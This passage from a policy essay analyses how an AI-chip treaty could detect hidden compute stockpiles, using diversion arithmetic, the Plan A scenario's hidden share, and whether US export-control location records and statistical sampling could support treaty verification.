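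MIRI thinks such a network, with tens of thousands of groups, would be very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit every site and one of them might talk. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 20,000 sites had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the network in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 86 per cent. But a technician or inspector who finds 16 chips in a back room may not realise that they belong to anything illegal. The discovery matters only if someone can link the group to others, for example through its network traffic, which a state can disguise. The simulator's results are also extrapolations to networks that nobody has built.

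### Small losses over several years

A state can also build up a hidden stock slowly. Suppose it diverts 1,600 chips a year, a tenth of the violation size, and inspectors repeat the plan of 379 inspections every year. In the first year, the chance of an alarm is 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for an honest state.

The chance of catching the cheating state later depends on how officials treat old losses. If they strike missing chips off the register every year, the annual chance stays at 11 per cent. Over ten years, the cheating state would have a 68 per cent chance of causing at least one alarm, compared with 36 per cent for an honest state, so a single alarm in that time would be weak evidence of cheating. By the end of the ten years, the cheating state would have diverted 16,000 chips.

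If missing chips stay on the register until somebody explains their absence, the inspectors' count of missing chips grows as more are diverted to the secret site. By the tenth year, the diverted chips would have a 90 per cent chance of setting off an alarm in that year's inspection alone. The treaty should therefore forbid states to write off chips simply because they have been missing for a long time. Operators would also have to resolve innocent losses promptly, or those would accumulate in the count too.

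The state may need far less than ten years, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violation requires. If the parties cut the compute limit to a third each year to keep up, the number needed falls from 16,000 chips to about 5,300 after one year and 1,800 after two. The state would have diverted 3,200 chips by the end of the second year, so it would have enough for a violation that year.

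New chips offer a much larger supply than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that stealing chips in transit becomes more worthwhile as the number needed for a violation falls. If sales followed their recent trend, companies sold about 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026. Diverting 0.1 per cent of that would have yielded 22,000, more than enough for the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example. Smuggling to China has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times its median for 2024.

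### Whether a small hidden share matters

A hidden stock of chips may be large enough to violate an agreement but too small to give its owner an advantage. *Plan A*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, relies on this argument. In it, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to data centres that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips from customer records and by looking for large data centres. It also estimates that if China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used it for military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

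The estimate of 98.5 per cent is much more optimistic than public data would justify, since Epoch AI could trace only about 78 per cent of the world's computing power to named companies. The higher estimate assumes that chip designers and factories open their records and that both governments cooperate in the search, so it describes what a serious effort could achieve.

The hidden share would still be large in absolute terms. Koopmanschap and Barten's world total, brought up to date, is about 42 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of that is 630,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could carry out about 79 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, so the verification system would have failed if its purpose was to enforce a limit on such runs.

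The hidden project is slow only compared with everyone else. In the scenario, companies keep developing AI in the inspected data centres, under a limit that both governments raise together. These companies have about 66 times as much compute as the hidden project for research and training, so the other side would probably have better AI throughout the decade. The estimate of more than ten years is a forecast of how AI research would progress under conditions that have never existed, and it could be far off.

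The advantage would also shrink with time. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that an agreement without trust becomes impossible once a few scattered supercomputers can train a dangerous model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the hidden project had access to the improvements, then in just under four years its 1.5 per cent could do as much as all the world's chips can do today. At a sixfold rate, it would take a little over two years. The monitored companies would have moved ahead by then, but a model that could, for instance, help design a biological weapon would still be dangerous even if more advanced models existed.

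The argument is much weaker for a treaty that stops development altogether. MIRI's draft would hold every other developer below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, possibly for decades, so a hidden project would face no faster competitors and could overtake all other developers with a single large run. 16,000 hidden chips could therefore be decisive, and inspectors would have to treat them as a violation even though they are less than 0.04 per cent of the world's stock.

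## Using export-control location records in a treaty count

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, American officials could have location records for millions of chips before anyone negotiates a treaty. A verifier could use these records to check what countries such as Malaysia and Singapore declare, but would learn much less from them about the United States and China, which together have more than four-fifths of the world's computing capacity.

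### Which chips the records would cover

Coverage depends on wording that Congress has not settled. In June, the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the defence bill. It would apply to data-centre AI chips, and computers containing them, when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would require no checks on chips in the United States. Chips already abroad would be exempt until their owners resold them or sent them to another country.

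The proposal also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies make for use in China. It would formally cover chips sold legally to China, because those are exports. But the checks are meant to show that chips haven't been illegally diverted to China, so they are pointless for chips that are allowed to be there.

According to Epoch AI's import data, 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China, and the other 18 per cent is elsewhere. At first the records would cover almost none of that 18 per cent, because companies exported those chips before the rules took effect. But Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips older than the rules would make up 38 per cent of the total after one year and 15 per cent after two. The table assumes that national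 shares stay the same and that nobody retires any chips.

| Illustrative share of world capacity | When the rules start | After one year | After two years | Useful location records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 72% | 72% | 72% | No |
| In China | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |
| Elsewhere, exported before the rules | 18% | 7% | 3% | Only after a resale or move |
| Elsewhere, exported under the rules | 0% | 11% | 15% | Yes |

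Even 11 per cent of today's world total, estimated earlier at 42 million H100-equivalents, would be about 4.6 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the capacity of about 60 large sites at 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is close to the earlier estimate.

The covered share could be smaller than in the table. According to 何, the United States acquired 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, which left less for the countries where the checks would apply.

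Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The rest came from Chinese factories and legal imports, including H20s (a weaker Nvidia model) equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. American location records would show only the chips smuggled after the rules took effect, listed as chips that stopped replying in the country they left.

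Chinese-made chips are still a small part of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that American approval of H200 sales has changed China's push to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models what would happen if Washington enforced its controls strictly. By 2030, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms could use if Chinese production grew slowly, but only five times as much if it grew quickly. American location records would not help a verifier tell how quickly Chinese production had grown.

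The exemption for chips in the United States also gives smugglers a way to avoid the records. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that companies can sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States without a licence. Chips smuggled out of the country after such a sale might never have had a location record.

### What the records would contain

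| Field | What a treaty count needs | What export checks would record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique number for every chip | The key or serial number of each covered chip |
| Owner | The owner and its parent company | The current end user, if Commerce keeps a record |
| Facility | An address and a server room | A region from pings, or an address from an audit |
| Continuous presence | Every move between two counts | Presence at the moment of each check |
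| Model and condition | The model, and whether the chip works | The model, and whether the chip replied |
| Hours of use | Active hours and utilisation | Nothing |

Identity is the most useful field for a treaty because a verifier can match serial numbers against a state's declaration. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and end user, and require designers, distributors and exporters to supply the information. But the text says only that Commerce "may" do so, so it could follow the law without building a central register. Reports to BIS when a check fails are also not mandatory, though the committee's March version would have made them compulsory.

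An end-user entry can be accurate and still not show who controls the chips. McGuire relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company. This would not matter if a treaty counted chips by territory, but a count by owner would require knowing who controls the Singaporean company. CNAS has proposed that exporters notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would at least keep the owner field up to date.

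The quality of the records would also vary, because Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. A company headquartered in the United States could periodically attest that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept them under secure control. The five American companies that own most of the world's computing power could use this option. A verifier might then have only a signed statement for their overseas data centres, while a smaller competitor's chips answered pings every day. The verifier would have to estimate a separate error rate for each method.

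Records from different dates don't add up to a reliable total. If an operator moves 5,000 chips from Malaysia to Indonesia between a March audit in Malaysia and a June audit in Indonesia, both audits will count them. A verifier can remove the duplicates if it has serial numbers, but not if it has only totals.

A verifier would need evidence other than location records to measure hours of use. It couldn't estimate active hours from the share of pings a chip answers, because an idle chip can reply and a chip cut off from the internet can keep training without replying. Operators already track each chip's power consumption and temperature, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but a treaty would have to provide separately for access to those records.

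### Who would hold the records

Ping results would go first to the chip's designer or whoever else ran the servers. Commerce could demand them, but Huizenga's text gives foreign governments no right to see them. It also applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which generally keep such information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

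Even the American government doesn't yet have all the information it wants. On 3 December 2026 senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, for the number of chips that had gone to Megaspeed, but he didn't give one. Megaspeed had reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list. McGuire concludes that investigators need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

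A treaty could give inspectors limited access to the location records. The United States could hand over a digital fingerprint of the complete, dated record and then reveal only the entries that inspectors picked at random. The fingerprint would stop the United States from rewriting the record later, and the sampling would avoid exposing every customer. But China would still have to trust data that American companies had collected under American law. It might accept the data as leads about chips in other countries, but probably not as proof of a total unless joint inspectors had tested the data.

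### Silent chips and targeted checks

Chips that don't reply are more likely than others to be broken, in storage, on an isolated network or in China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import to the mainland. A verifier who counted all these unresponsive chips as diverted would report more than 37 violations of 16,000 chips each, while one who left them out would lose track of a very large stock.

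Suppose export checks cover 200,000 of the invented state's chips, of which 190,000 reply and 10,000 don't. Anywhere from none to all of the 10,000 silent chips could be missing. To estimate how many are, inspectors can pick 400 of them at random and search for each one. If they can't find 48, or 12 per cent, the best estimate is that 1,200 of the 10,000 are missing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 900 to 1,500. Survey researchers use the same method, known as double sampling, to correct for people who don't answer questionnaires.

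The follow-up works only if inspectors pursue all 400 chips, including those that are hard to reach. If they replaced an inaccessible chip with one in a more cooperative data centre, they would bring back the bias they were trying to remove.

Inspectors also have to check a random sample of the chips that reply, in case some are decoys. If they examine 300 of the 190,000 and all are genuine, up to 1,900 could still be decoys, which is more than the estimated number missing among the silent chips.

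Many export checks target shipments or buyers that officials already suspect. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Targeting these shipments makes sense for catching smugglers, but a verifier who counted only the missing chips found this way would understate the national total of missing chips. Applying the risky buyers' loss rate to every chip would overstate it, as in the earlier sampling example.

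Weighting corrects both errors if inspectors sample risky and ordinary buyers' chips at random. Suppose that risky buyers have 20,000 of the 200,000 covered chips. Inspectors check 1,000 of these and find 50 missing, then check 1,000 of the other 180,000 and find five missing. Each chip checked at a risky buyer represents 20 chips, and each of the others represents 180, so the estimate is:

50 × 20 + 5 × 180 = 1,900

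The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 1,100 to 2,700. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five missing chips in the low-risk group, because each carries a large weight. The best way to narrow the interval would be to check more low-risk chips, which an enforcement officer has little reason to do.

Weighting also requires knowing how likely each chip was to be selected. An officer who follows a tip or a hunch can't give that probability, so a verifier can't weight the results to correct for how the chips were chosen. The verifier needs a separate random audit of all covered chips, including those whose owners only sign statements.

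A random audit of exported chips would also help enforcement agencies, because nobody has measured what share of smuggling they detect. Epoch AI guessed a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The audit could replace part of this guess with a measurement, though it couldn't find chips that never entered the records.

### Whether a treaty should reuse the system

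Avellar argues that export controls offer a chance to test methods that could later support broader AI agreements, while improving enforcement in the meantime. A treaty body starting from nothing would have to assign identifiers, agree on record formats and learn how often correctly reported chips fail their checks. An export system could have done much of this already, especially if regulators combined location checks with a central chip registry, as IAPS suggests. Avellar also discusses independent auditors accredited by BIS. No such accreditation system exists yet, but if one did, a treaty body could recruit auditors from it.

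Huizenga's text would also produce evidence about tampering, which a treaty needs. Commerce would have to assess how easily someone could tamper with the checks and estimate the cost of doing so at scale, first within two years and then annually for three years. But some of this might be in a classified annex, and the United States would have reason not to show China how to defeat the system.

The case against reusing these records is that the system would be designed for one country to keep its chips away from another. It would exempt the United States, where most of the capacity is, and its records could be useful for export control without including an exact address or any measure of use. Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could also, under some conditions, waive the requirements if they burdened American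 competitiveness too much. A waiver would leave a gap in the records that a treaty verifier couldn't fill later.

Beijing has already denounced the American chip bills, and it might also object that a treaty based on the same servers and registers is a way of extending export controls. Reciprocal checks on chips in the United States would answer part of this objection, but American companies and officials might resist giving foreign inspectors the access they expect from others.

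Parts of the design can still change, because a company can update software and record formats much more easily than it can replace millions of chips. The designer can also record each chip's identifying key wherever it sells the chip, so a register could include chips in the United States even if the Act did not require checks on them. Security is harder to fix, because software checks that make smuggling expensive may not stop a government from faking replies, and better records would not solve that problem.

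It therefore seems worthwhile to reuse the identifiers, trained auditors and measured error rates, but not the total. The verifier would still need factory records, declarations from both the United States and China, and its own random inspections. If Commerce wanted to keep a treaty possible, it could start by recording which facility each chip is in and reserving some inspections for a random sample. Both steps would also help it catch smugglers.
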